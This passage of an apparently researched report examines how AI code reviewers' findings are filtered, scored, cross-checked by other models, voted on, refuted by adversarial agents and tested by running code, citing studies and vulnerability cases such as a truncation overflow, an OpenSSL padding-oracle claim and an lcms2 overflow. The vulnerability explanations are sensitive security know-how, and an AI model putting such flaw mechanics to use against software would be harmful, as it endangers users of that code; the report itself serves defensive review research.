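A filter must first extract a claim from the language model's free-text comment. It may extract the wrong one, because the comment may combine several claims, leave out the condition that matters or describe a path that isn't in the program. The comment may also be persuasive, and *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report may bias a model that judges it. A filter built on a model similar to the reviewer may share its misunderstanding, which is one argument for using a model from another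 family.

However, some of a model's errors, such as invented functions, are easier to catch. None of these studies ran the same filter on both analyser warnings and an AI reviewer's comments, so a filter's success rate on warnings is at best a rough guide to how well it would handle comments.

### The real bugs that a filter drops

One execution that triggers an error is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning means ruling out every such execution. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, illustrate the difference with a flaw in an Android sound driver, simplified here:

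```c
if (value > 16) return -EINVAL;   // value is a 64-bit number
int n = value;                    // n has only 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];          // items has 16 places, 0 to 15
```

A user can make the loop write outside the array by supplying −(2³² − 17). This number is negative, so it passes the check in the first line, but truncating it to 32 bits turns it into 17, and the loop then writes to `items[16]`. The first line seems to keep the loop within bounds, and both an LLM filter and human reviewers had dismissed the warning.

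Li, Zhou and colleagues built EVIDENT, a filter that relies on a static analyser, Frama-C/Eva, instead of the model's judgement. The model writes a small program that sets up the code around the warning, and the analyser calculates whether any input can cause the error. EVIDENT drops the warning only if the analyser rules the error out and the small program passes checks that it has not excluded relevant inputs or skipped part of the reported path.

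The researchers used 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs, to compare EVIDENT with filters in which the model decides which warnings to keep. All the filters in the table used GPT-5.5. Recall is the share of the 40 bugs that the filter kept.

| Filter | Real bugs kept | False alarms kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 160 | 20% | 100% |
| Codex | 22 | 36 | 38% | 55% |
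| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | 29 | 37 | 44% | 73% |
| BugLens | 26 | 33 | 44% | 65% |
| EVIDENT | 40 | 58 | 41% | 100% |

Every filter roughly doubled precision. BugLens had higher precision than EVIDENT, but it discarded 14 real bugs. When told to be careful, Codex kept seven more real bugs and let through only one more false alarm, but it still discarded 11 real ones. When GPT-5.5 was given Eva's results and made the final decision, it discarded four real bugs that Eva had kept.

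EVIDENT's perfect recall may not hold on other warnings. Li, Zhou and colleagues developed its checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. Losing none of 40 bugs is also compatible with a true loss rate of several per cent. The method also needs a warning that states the path and the exact error, which a language model's comment may not include.

When a filter drops a finding, it accepts a claim that the code is safe, and models seem to check such claims less carefully than claims that code is unsafe. Liu and Gao gave models functions from PrimeVul with invented notes. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Testing each note against the code in a separate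 call, then showing the model which notes were wrong, recovered 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was about half that and could be due to chance.

### Confidence scores and cut-offs

Many filters give each finding a score instead of a yes or no, and drop those below a cut-off. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) describes a company's system in which the reviewing models score their own comments on three questions. The system discards any comment that scores 4 or less on either of the first two questions, then keeps those that score highest on the third.

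Suppose that a reviewer reports 100 findings, 40 of them real, and a filter scores each from 1 to 10.

| Keep scores of | Findings kept | Real bugs kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 100 | 40 | 40% | 100% |
| 7 or more | 50 | 30 | 60% | 75% |
| 9 or more | 20 | 16 | 80% | 40% |

Raising the score cut-off only removes findings, so recall stays the same or falls. Precision rises only if real findings tend to score higher than false ones. If the scores were random, a higher cut-off would discard real findings and leave precision about the same.

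Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so about 90% of findings scored at 90% are real. A cut-off can work without calibration if real findings generally score higher than false ones, but the scores alone don't show where to set it. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) cites studies in which models' confidence in their own code often didn't match whether it worked. Developers can correct scores by fitting a curve to past results. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that corrected scores based on smaller parts of a code revision allowed a wider range of useful cut-offs than one raw score for the whole revision. A correction fitted to one project may fail on another where fewer of the findings are real.

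Models also tend to give many items the same score, which makes a cut-off hard to adjust. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) used a model to score about 175,000 review comments for a training set. Raising the minimum quality score from 4 to 5 removed almost nothing, but raising it to the next available cut-off, 6, cut the share of comments kept from 92% to 53%.

To set a cut-off sensibly, a team needs to know what the filter drops. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, argues that a precision figure means little without the share of deletions that were wrong. Kwon gives the example of the filter in Alibaba's open-source reviewer, whose prompt includes a warning that removing a correct comment "silently destroys a real finding" and an instruction to keep comments by default. But the software keeps no list or count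 of the comments it removes. A team that keeps the dropped findings can check a random sample of them. If a filter drops 200 findings a month and 5 out of a sample of 50 are real, it is losing about 20 real findings a month.

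## Review by a second model

Two reviews usually find more bugs than one, even if the same model does both. A different model is only worth using for the second review if it finds more than the first model would on another attempt.

When AI reviews a pull request written by an AI agent, the reviewer is usually the same product that wrote it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 208,145 such pull requests, compared with 45,269 reviewed by a different product. Some of those 45,269 may not have been reviewed by a second model either, since two products can run on the same model.

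### Ten kinds of review

Song published the most direct comparison in October 2026. He reused 30 Korean code samples, tutorials and talk scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from his *Cross-Context Review*. Each contains five planted errors of different types, such as a wrong fact or an internal contradiction, making 150 in total. Song tried ten kinds of review, four by Claude and six by models from other developers, and ran each three times on every item. He excluded 44 of the 900 sessions, 30 because their records were doubtful and 14 because they had failed.

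| Reviewer | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Sample and original request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Sample only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sample only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Sample only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sample only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
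| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sample and original request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sample and original request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, subagent | Sample and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | Conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over Claude in a fresh session could be due to chance. Only the second pass in the same session differed significantly from the fresh-session review, and it was worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had no advantage over Claude despite coming from another developer.

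Song used software to match findings to planted errors. A finding scored 3 points for naming the exact line, or 1 point for naming a line within five lines of it. It could earn up to 4 more points for sharing keywords with the answer key, and 1 for naming the right type of error. A finding needed two points to match, so one on the right line counted even if it described a different problem, and one three lines away counted if it named the right type. As in his study of repeated rounds, a correct finding about an unplanted flaw counted as false.

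### A different model or just another attempt

In the first of the three runs, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, both working from the sample alone. They found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 and missed 65. The fair comparison for this combined total is with the totals from other pairs of reviews.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
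|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (57%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews. But a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together, so GPT-5.4 may have been better at this task. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came within six errors of the mixed pair, a gap that could be chance. This last comparison excludes one sample because a GPT-5.4 session failed. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a stronger one.

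Still, changing the model changed which errors were found. When two sessions used the same model, both found 52–62% of the planted errors that either found. When one session used Claude and the other an outside model, the overlap was 37–46%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total number of errors found only from 85 to 87.

The 57% is also favourable because the comparison uses the best of Claude's three fresh-session runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. With other runs, the mixed pair found as few as 45%, and two Claude reviews found as few as 30%.

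Song doesn't report how many false findings each pair produced. His totals average about 3.8 per outside review, and his earlier study gives 3.1 per fresh-session review. Merging the two lists would leave up to about seven false findings to check for each sample.

He also repeated the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public set of 900 model answers, 649 of which contain errors. The mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the model that had written the answers, which could again be due to chance. The models in that set date from early 2024.

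### Code, and the mistakes of outsiders

On the ten code samples, Claude in a fresh session had a precision of 46.9%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.4 when it received the original request along with the code. Recall was 36.7% for Claude and 40.0% for GPT-5.4, a difference of fewer than two errors out of 50. F1 was 40.7% for Claude and 37.2% for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 saw only the code, its F1 fell to 29.8%. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 had the higher F1, at 42.1% compared with 24.5% for Claude.

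Song speculates that Claude may understand its own programming patterns better than an outsider does. In BOBA-Bench, however, models judged their own code no better than other models' code. That result rests on only ten samples of each kind, so I would not use it to choose a reviewer.

Outside models also produced false findings because of gaps in their own knowledge. By Song's keyword count, which nobody checked by hand, these made up 187 (9.4%) of the 1,995 false findings from outside models. In 136 of the 187, the false finding was that a feature or tool Claude had used did not exist.

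Severity ratings did little to distinguish true findings from false ones. Outside models rated 70% of their true findings and 55% of their false ones Major or Critical.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

Claude wrote all 30 samples, so it was always reviewing its own work. Nobody audited the software that matched findings to the answer key, and a language mismatch may have skewed the matching. The answer key was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. A correct finding in English would share few keywords with the key, so Claude may have found more than the 56 errors it was credited with.

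Song has the raw output of the reviews by outside models, but for the 360 reviews by Claude he has only files into which another Claude session had copied the results. He calls these records unverified. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory that was. None of its findings mention the answer key, but Song can't rule out that the model had access to it.

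### Mistakes that models share

A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one misses, so its value depends on how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

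Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. Using the two best models from two companies may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves. A reviewer that shares the misunderstanding of the code's author would approve the bug for the same reason, although code review differs greatly from grading multiple-choice answers.

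Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

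Of the 27 programs the students wrote, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. For example, four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

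*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Five agent products produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from different products often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Many of the agents had made the same geometric mistake. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a flat triangle, that circle is far too big. The points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

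Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173. Ron and colleagues tested only one specification, so the size of the gain may differ for other programs.

### What an extra vote is worth

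The correlation between two reviewers' errors, written φ, is 0 if a mistake by one says nothing about the other and 1 if they always fail together. In Song's first run, Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 errors, Claude alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and neither found 65. This gives

φ = (35 × 65 − 21 × 29) / √(56 × 94 × 64 × 86) ≈ 0.31

Part of this correlation simply reflects that some errors are harder to find than others.

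Suppose two reviewers each approve a share *p* of wrong patches. Both approve the same wrong patch with probability *p*² + φ × *p* × (1 − *p*). If *p* is 40%, one reviewer approves 40 of 100 wrong patches, and adding a second changes that number as follows.

| Correlation φ | Wrong patches that both approve | Extra patches the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.31 | 23 | 17 |
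| 0.39 | 25 | 15 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

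effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

At a correlation of 0.39, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, three to 1.7 and nine to 2.2. Adding more judges would never raise the equivalent above 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing developers in an e-commerce labelling task, with a correlation of 0.34 across model families and 0.53 within them. Its 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel beat each individual judge.

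Neither task involves code, and Kohli warns that code review may differ. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested reviewers on pairs of patches, without letting them run tools. The strongest single reviewer was 73.5% accurate. Votes, medians and several more elaborate ways of combining reviewers did not clearly beat it. The best combination scored one percentage point higher, which could be chance.

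### Rules for combining reviewers

The simplest rule for combining reviews is the union, which keeps every finding that any reviewer reports. It can raise recall but never lower it, and it also collects every reviewer's false findings. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tests a version in which a model merges several reviews of the same pull request into one report. The merged reports improved mostly in recall.

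Other rules have several models vote on findings that already exist. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), using feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback, and the same 14 judged whether each comment was valid. People checked the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. A fifth of the invalid comments referred to code that did not exist.

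The judges approved comments too readily. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. All 14 judges failed to reject the same 26% of the invalid comments, so no voting rule could catch those.

The table applies their rates to 1,000 comments, 925 of them valid. Recall here means the share of valid comments that the rule keeps.

| Rule | Valid kept | Invalid kept | Precision | Recall |
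|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 925 | 75 | 92.5% | 100% |
| Union: keep if any judge accepts | Nearly all | 74 | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| Majority: keep if at least 8 accept | Not reported | 61 | At most 94% | Not reported |
| Minority veto: drop if at least 4 reject | 883 | 52 | 94% | 95.5% |
| Unanimity: keep if all 14 accept | 537 | At most 20 | At least 96% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 775 | 35 | 96% | 84% |

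A majority vote removed only 19% of the invalid comments, because it keeps any comment that most of the judges accept as valid. The minority veto removed 31%. Jain and colleagues prefer the veto, but they chose its threshold of four using the human labels, and another set of judges would need its own threshold.

The veto also dropped more valid comments (42) than invalid ones (23), because so few comments were invalid. If half of 1,000 comments were invalid and the judges' error rates stayed the same, the veto would drop about 155 invalid comments and 23 valid ones, and precision would rise from 50% to 58%.

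Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, had a J of 0.37, compared with 0.26 for the veto by all 14 models, so the panel was worse than its best member at telling valid comments from invalid ones. A team would need labelled examples to identify the best member.

Missing votes were also a problem for rules that require a certain number of approvals. Almost 10% of the verdicts were absent or unreadable, and such a rule treats each of these as a rejection. The veto counts only actual rejections, so the missing verdicts hardly affected it.

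When models vote on whether to accept code, rather than on whether a finding is real, requiring unanimity catches more bugs instead of fewer, because a single objection blocks the code. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on AI-written database queries, with committees of one to six open models. They chose unanimity over a majority because accepting a wrong query is worse than sending a good one to a person, and because a majority can share a bias. Small committees of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the committee.

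Each added member can only reduce approvals of both good and bad code. A strict enough policy approves nothing. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, every modular system tested rejected all the patches when accepting a wrong patch counted as ten times worse than rejecting a good one.

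## Reviewers instructed to refute a finding

Model judges tend to accept findings too readily, as the votes on students' programs showed. One response is to make some reviewers refuters, who try to disprove a finding instead of weighing it. The finding moves on only if the attempt fails. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. Agarwal developed it alone over 31 days, alongside a full-time job, while looking for defects in seven targets that included security libraries, compilers and the ISO C++ standard.

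### From candidate to disclosure

The system's agents first compile past vulnerabilities in the target and in similar software, and a search of the git history identifies the code that has changed most in the past year. At least three agents called hunters then search separate parts of the latest stable release for candidates, which are untested findings. Each hunter gets different background, such as past bugs or the text of a specification, and has to explain why its candidate might not be exploitable. After a few candidates have gone through the later stages, new hunters learn which ones survived and why the others failed.

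Every candidate then faces four stages.

| Stage | Reviewers | What they receive | What moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One advocate, two refuters | The refuters get only the claim, without the advocate's reasoning | Candidates with a plausible exploit that neither refuter has disproved from the code |
| B | Two advocates, three refuters | One advocate and one refuter get a full summary of the work so far, one of each starts afresh, and a refuter on a stronger model gets selected parts | Candidates that survive again |
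| C | Agents that run the software | The candidate and a working copy of the software | Candidates that a test confirms, with a revised severity rating |
| D | At least one critic from another model family | A short summary and the relevant entry points in the code | Candidates for a person to review before disclosure |

The advocates are meant to keep refuters from dismissing real bugs. In the earlier example of a function that puts a folder name into a shell command, an advocate would look for a caller that passes text from a web form, while a refuter would try to show that every caller passes a fixed name. The refuters in stage A don't see the advocate's argument, because a persuasive argument could lead them to read the code the same way.

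Agarwal calls the stage C test mandatory, but a candidate with strong arguments and no test result can still go on to stage D with a flag. Refuters also challenge the severity rating in stage C, and lowered it in eight of the nine cases Agarwal measured.

Stage D uses another model family because models from the same family may share a mistake. If the critic disproves only part of a claim, the candidate returns to an earlier stage. In the campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems, an outside critic found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first family's agents had approved. It also found three bugs that those agents had missed.

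### What the removal rates show

The security campaigns produced about 171 candidates. The process removed about 135 of them (79%) and left about 36. According to Agarwal, stage A removed about 63% of the candidates and stage B about 42% of those that remained.

These figures are not quite consistent, probably because the stage counts are reconstructions. The first two rates reduce 171 candidates to about 37, which leaves only one removal for stages C and D, but Agarwal credits the critics from another family with about five. The procedure kept changing during the campaigns. Agarwal later assigned each removal to a stage of the final version, and no second person checked the assignments. Some campaigns also added new candidates partway through.

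Two later campaigns, on the colour-management library lcms2 and the encryption library wolfSSL, were a fairer test of the finished procedure because, according to Agarwal, they did not help to shape it. The procedure removed 25 of 30 candidates (83%). With so few candidates, the 95% interval is about 66% to 93%. The wolfSSL campaign did add a rule, however. After a proof of concept detected its own calculation instead of a leak from the library, Agarwal began to require that proofs of concept measure the target's behaviour.

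A removal rate is weak evidence of quality, since a filter that deleted four in five candidates at random would have about the same rate. The rate also depends heavily on what the hunters submit. When Agarwal used the method on the C++ standard, about 20 of 23 candidates survived.

The system's precision, meaning the share of the 36 survivors that were real, is unknown because some reports were still waiting for maintainers in April. Agarwal reports "36+" outcomes, but this is a different count, which includes more than 20 defects in written standards and three compiler bugs. About 13 of the listed outcomes concern security: four CVEs, eight merged fixes without a CVE and at least one compliance problem.

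### The OpenSSL padding oracle

The worst failure came in an early campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and involved a claim about CMS, a format for encrypted messages. The sender encrypts the message with a one-time key, adds padding (extra bytes in a set pattern) to that key, and encrypts the padded key with the receiver's public key.

In a Bleichenbacher attack, the attacker sends the receiver many altered versions of the encrypted key and watches how it responds. If the responses reveal which versions have valid padding after decryption, the attacker can gradually work out the key. Cryptographers call a system that leaks this information a padding oracle.

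The agents wrongly assumed that valid padding always meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. If it did, messages with valid padding would decrypt and the rest would fail, so an attacker could tell them apart. But this is true only of the original, unaltered message. If an altered version happens to have valid padding, the key inside it is wrong, so the message fails its integrity check. The attacker sees the same failure as with invalid padding and can't tell the two cases apart.

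Ten agents assigned to review the claim all confirmed it, including an arbiter on a stronger model, and gave it a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. A separate session without the earlier context then compiled OpenSSL and ran a test with three cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so the oracle did not exist. (Agarwal sometimes writes that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw. That is the size of the whole campaign, and the detailed account mentions only the ten reviewers.)

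According to Agarwal, the agents that endorsed the claim included adversarial reviewers. They could have disproved it by reasoning, since the mistake is simple once someone points it out. But a reviewer can only attack an assumption it notices, and these reviewers shared the one behind the claim.

The procedure was still unfinished at the time of this failure, which led Agarwal to add the testing stage. A second OpenSSL campaign led to a CVE of moderate severity. Its hunters also had better background material, so the result can't be credited to the testing stage alone.

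### The lcms2 overflow that every refuter rejected

The agents made the opposite mistake with lcms2. Its function `CubeSize()` calculates the size of a colour table by multiplying the table's dimensions, and the result can exceed the largest number the variable can hold. In the fourth round of review, the agents unanimously rejected this finding with the verdict "DO NOT FILE" because they concluded that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB and had no plausible way to deliver it.

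Agarwal overrode the verdict, and an agent with a new assignment searched for other combinations of dimensions. It found one that triggered the overflow with a 4.8 KB file, about 36,000 times smaller. The flaw is now CVE-2026-41254.

The refuters rejected the finding because the trigger they knew about was impractical. They had not denied that the overflow existed, and they had not ruled out a smaller trigger. The advocates in stages A and B are supposed to prevent this kind of loss, but here a person had to reopen the case. Agarwal suggests adding an agent that automatically tries to revive any unanimously rejected finding, but has not tested the idea.

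In the wolfSSL campaign, three agents studying how the library erases private keys from memory read the same specification and made the same mistake about the order of some bytes. A refuter that hadn't been given their conclusions noticed the mistake and corrected it. The refuter also ran on a stronger model, so its success may not have been due to starting without those conclusions.

Agreement among agents can be a reason for more confidence in a verdict. Kohli's nine judges, for example, were wrong much less often when they all agreed. Agarwal goes too far in concluding, from cases where agents agreed and were wrong, that agreement should not by itself raise confidence. Those cases are memorable because they were failures, and nobody counted how often unanimous agents were right.

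### How much one campaign can prove

Agarwal acknowledges that the evidence is limited. One person with security expertise ran everything, chose the targets and made the final decisions, and nobody has repeated the work. The choice of target clearly mattered, since about 15 agents found two CVEs in libfuse while more than 80 found none in Chrome. No experiment tested the system with one part removed, so it's unclear from the results whether the refuters contributed more than the advocates, the tests or the outside critic.

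Agarwal also did not measure recall. Assuming all 36 survivors were real, the process kept about 84% of the real bugs it was given if 5% of the 135 rejected candidates were also real, and about 57% if 20% were. Both shares are plausible, since the models in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* also rejected many real findings.

The evidence for reviewing in a fresh session has also weakened. Agarwal cites an early result from Song in which fresh-session review clearly beat same-session review. That result used only the first of three runs, and the advantage was no longer reliable when Song reanalysed the usable runs in October.

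Other research supports limiting what a reviewer sees. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that models judge more leniently when their input includes an earlier audit and repair. Liu and Gao cite a study of code comments with invented safety claims, in which hiding the comments from the model protected it better than telling it to distrust them.

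### Mock courts

Other systems have one side attack a finding and another defend it, then reach a verdict. Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) present VulTrial, a mock court with four agents, in *Let the Trial Begin*. A "security researcher" lists possible vulnerabilities in a function, and a "code author" disputes each one or proposes a remedy. A "moderator" summarises both sides, and a "review board" decides. Unlike Agarwal's refuters in stage A, the code author sees the full case against the code. None of the four agents sees any code outside the function.

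*AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents more evidence. Ordinary software first traces where each suspicious variable comes from and where it goes, across several files if necessary. One agent argues that the code is exploitable, then that it is safe, and then decides. An auditor checks the reasoning against the trace and may overturn the verdict only if it names a specific flaw.

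Both groups tested their systems on 435 PrimeVul pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The rates for VulTrial below are calculated from its results on pairs.

| System | Recall | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial, GPT-4o | 60% | 53% | 0.07 |
| The same, code author trained on examples | 21% | 16% | 0.05 |
| VulTrial, moderator trained on examples | 57% | 47% | 0.10 |
| The same, without a code author | 78% | 74% | 0.05 |
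| AEGIS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50% | 37% | 0.14 |
| AEGIS without the auditor | 69% | 61% | 0.08 |
| AEGIS without the two-sided argument | 19% | 13% | 0.06 |

Adding a code author agent, which can dispute claimed vulnerabilities, to VulTrial lowered the false alarm rate by 27 percentage points but also lowered recall by 21. Youden's J (recall minus the false alarm rate) doubled to 0.10, so the agent did more than make the system flag fewer functions, but 0.10 is still close to chance. After training on 50 pairs of examples, the agent went from accepting about two claims for each one it disputed to disputing about four for each one it accepted, and the system missed nearly four out of five vulnerable functions.

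More rounds of argument did not help either. J fell from 0.10 after one round to 0.08 after two and 0.07 after three, as the code author conceded more claims each time.

Widyasari and colleagues conclude that all four agents are essential. The evidence that the moderator is essential is doubtful, because the published results without a moderator match those for a version with three trained agents to two decimal places. One set is probably a copying error.

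AEGIS got both functions right in 122 pairs, compared with 96 for the best version of VulTrial. The 122 comes from the best of ten settings that Fang and colleagues tried on the same pairs, so it is probably a little high. ReVD, a small model trained on PrimeVul, had a slightly higher J than AEGIS (0.16) despite a false alarm rate of 58%. All of these systems use older models, and the scores may not carry over to current ones.

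A mock court can also serve as a filter in a larger system. *TitanCA* (2026) describes a system that has found more than 100 CVEs and uses VulTrial to make the final decision on open-source code. This shows that VulTrial can accept real vulnerabilities, but not how many it rejects.

### The vulnerabilities that an auditor discarded

Before the audit, AEGIS flagged about 300 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 265 of the 435 repaired ones. The auditor overturned 186 verdicts, nearly all from "vulnerable" to "safe". It was right in 105 cases and discarded a real vulnerability in the other 81.

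The auditor therefore removed 40% of the false alarms and 27% of the correct findings. Precision rose only from 53% to 58%.

Fang and colleagues found that the lost vulnerabilities were most often reads or writes outside a buffer and uses of NULL pointers. The fault in such bugs is usually a missing check, which an agent can't point to in the code as it could an existing one. When the first agent correctly argued that nothing limited the size of a buffer, the auditor tended to dismiss this as speculation. A refuter that demands a line of code as proof will probably have the same bias.

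*ARBITRA* (2026) reports a similar problem in a related task, identifying attackers' techniques in written threat reports. The system normally has several models argue about each item. Replacing the argument with a single call to a verifier model lowered the scores of the versions trained on examples of reasoning, mainly because the verifier rejected correct items. Versions without that training scored about the same with either method.

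### When debate lowers accuracy

Agents in an ordinary debate read each other's answers and may change their own, unlike in a mock court, where each agent keeps its role. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested such debates with groups of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini and two small open models. The agents answered questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then had two rounds to revise their answers after reading the others' reasoning. The majority answer was taken as the group's answer.

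Ten groups of agents each debated three sets of questions, which gave 30 comparisons between a vote after the debate and a vote on the original answers. The vote after the debate was less accurate in 21 of them, including all ten on common-sense questions, though some of the changes were small enough to be chance. The largest fall was from 40% to 28%, in a group of small open models. Agents often gave up a correct answer to agree with a wrong one.

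The instructions may have encouraged this, because they described the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and did not tell the agents to refute it. The experiment therefore supports keeping reviewers apart until they have reached their own verdicts, as Agarwal mostly does, but it does not test refuters. The tasks also did not involve code, and stronger models may be less easily swayed.

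### Is it better to refute than to confirm?

A fair test of refuters would give one model the same findings and code twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to refute the findings. People would then check every finding the model rejected in either run. No published study seems to have done this for code review or security findings.

Without such a test, a refuter may just be a stricter judge. The GPT reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study were strict with correct and wrong code alike, so their strictness was almost useless. Liu and Gao also cite a study of eight models on PrimeVul, in which hints about a function's author or an earlier verdict mainly changed how willing the models were to flag code, with less effect on how well they told vulnerable code from safe code. An instruction to refute could do the same.

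The closest controlled test concerns actions instead of findings. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, November 2026) studied agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. An agent looking for confirmation would find the amount and the guest list and go ahead, while one looking for a mistake might check the messages and discover that a guest had cancelled.

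Before each action that changes something, the system states what the action should achieve, lists specific ways in which it could be wrong, and looks up data to test each suspicion. It stops the action if it confirms even one suspicion, but not if it is merely unable to settle one.

Oh and colleagues varied two parts of this separately, using the model Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the share of difficult tasks completed.

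| What the agent looks for | With a list of points written before checking | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Evidence for the action | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for contrary evidence improved results by 5.6 percentage points when the agent first wrote down what to check, but by only 0.1 when it didn't. Writing the list helped whether or not the agent looked for contrary evidence. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent that raises and checks doubts at the same time tends to raise only those it can easily dismiss. The full system's results typically varied by about three points between runs, so the 5.6-point gain is promising but not conclusive.

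The result may not carry over to bug reports. The study compared trying to refute with looking for confirmation, not with a neutral instruction. Wrong rejections also do less harm with these agents than in bug reporting. In the main experiments, the system rejected 54% of the actions it checked, but the agent could then propose a better one. When a refuter wrongly rejects a finding, the bug usually disappears from the list of findings.

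A team could adopt the rule that an unresolved doubt doesn't count as a refutation. Under that rule, the agents reviewing lcms2 could have rejected the overflow finding only after showing that no file smaller than 174 MB could trigger the overflow.

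## Confirming a finding by running the code

Running the code can settle a dispute about a finding if the finding predicts something a person or program can observe. In the lcms2 case, a 4.8 KB file that triggers the overflow settled a dispute that a unanimous panel of agents had judged wrongly. In the OpenSSL case, one test with three inputs disproved a claim that ten agents had endorsed.

### From a claim to a reproducible failure

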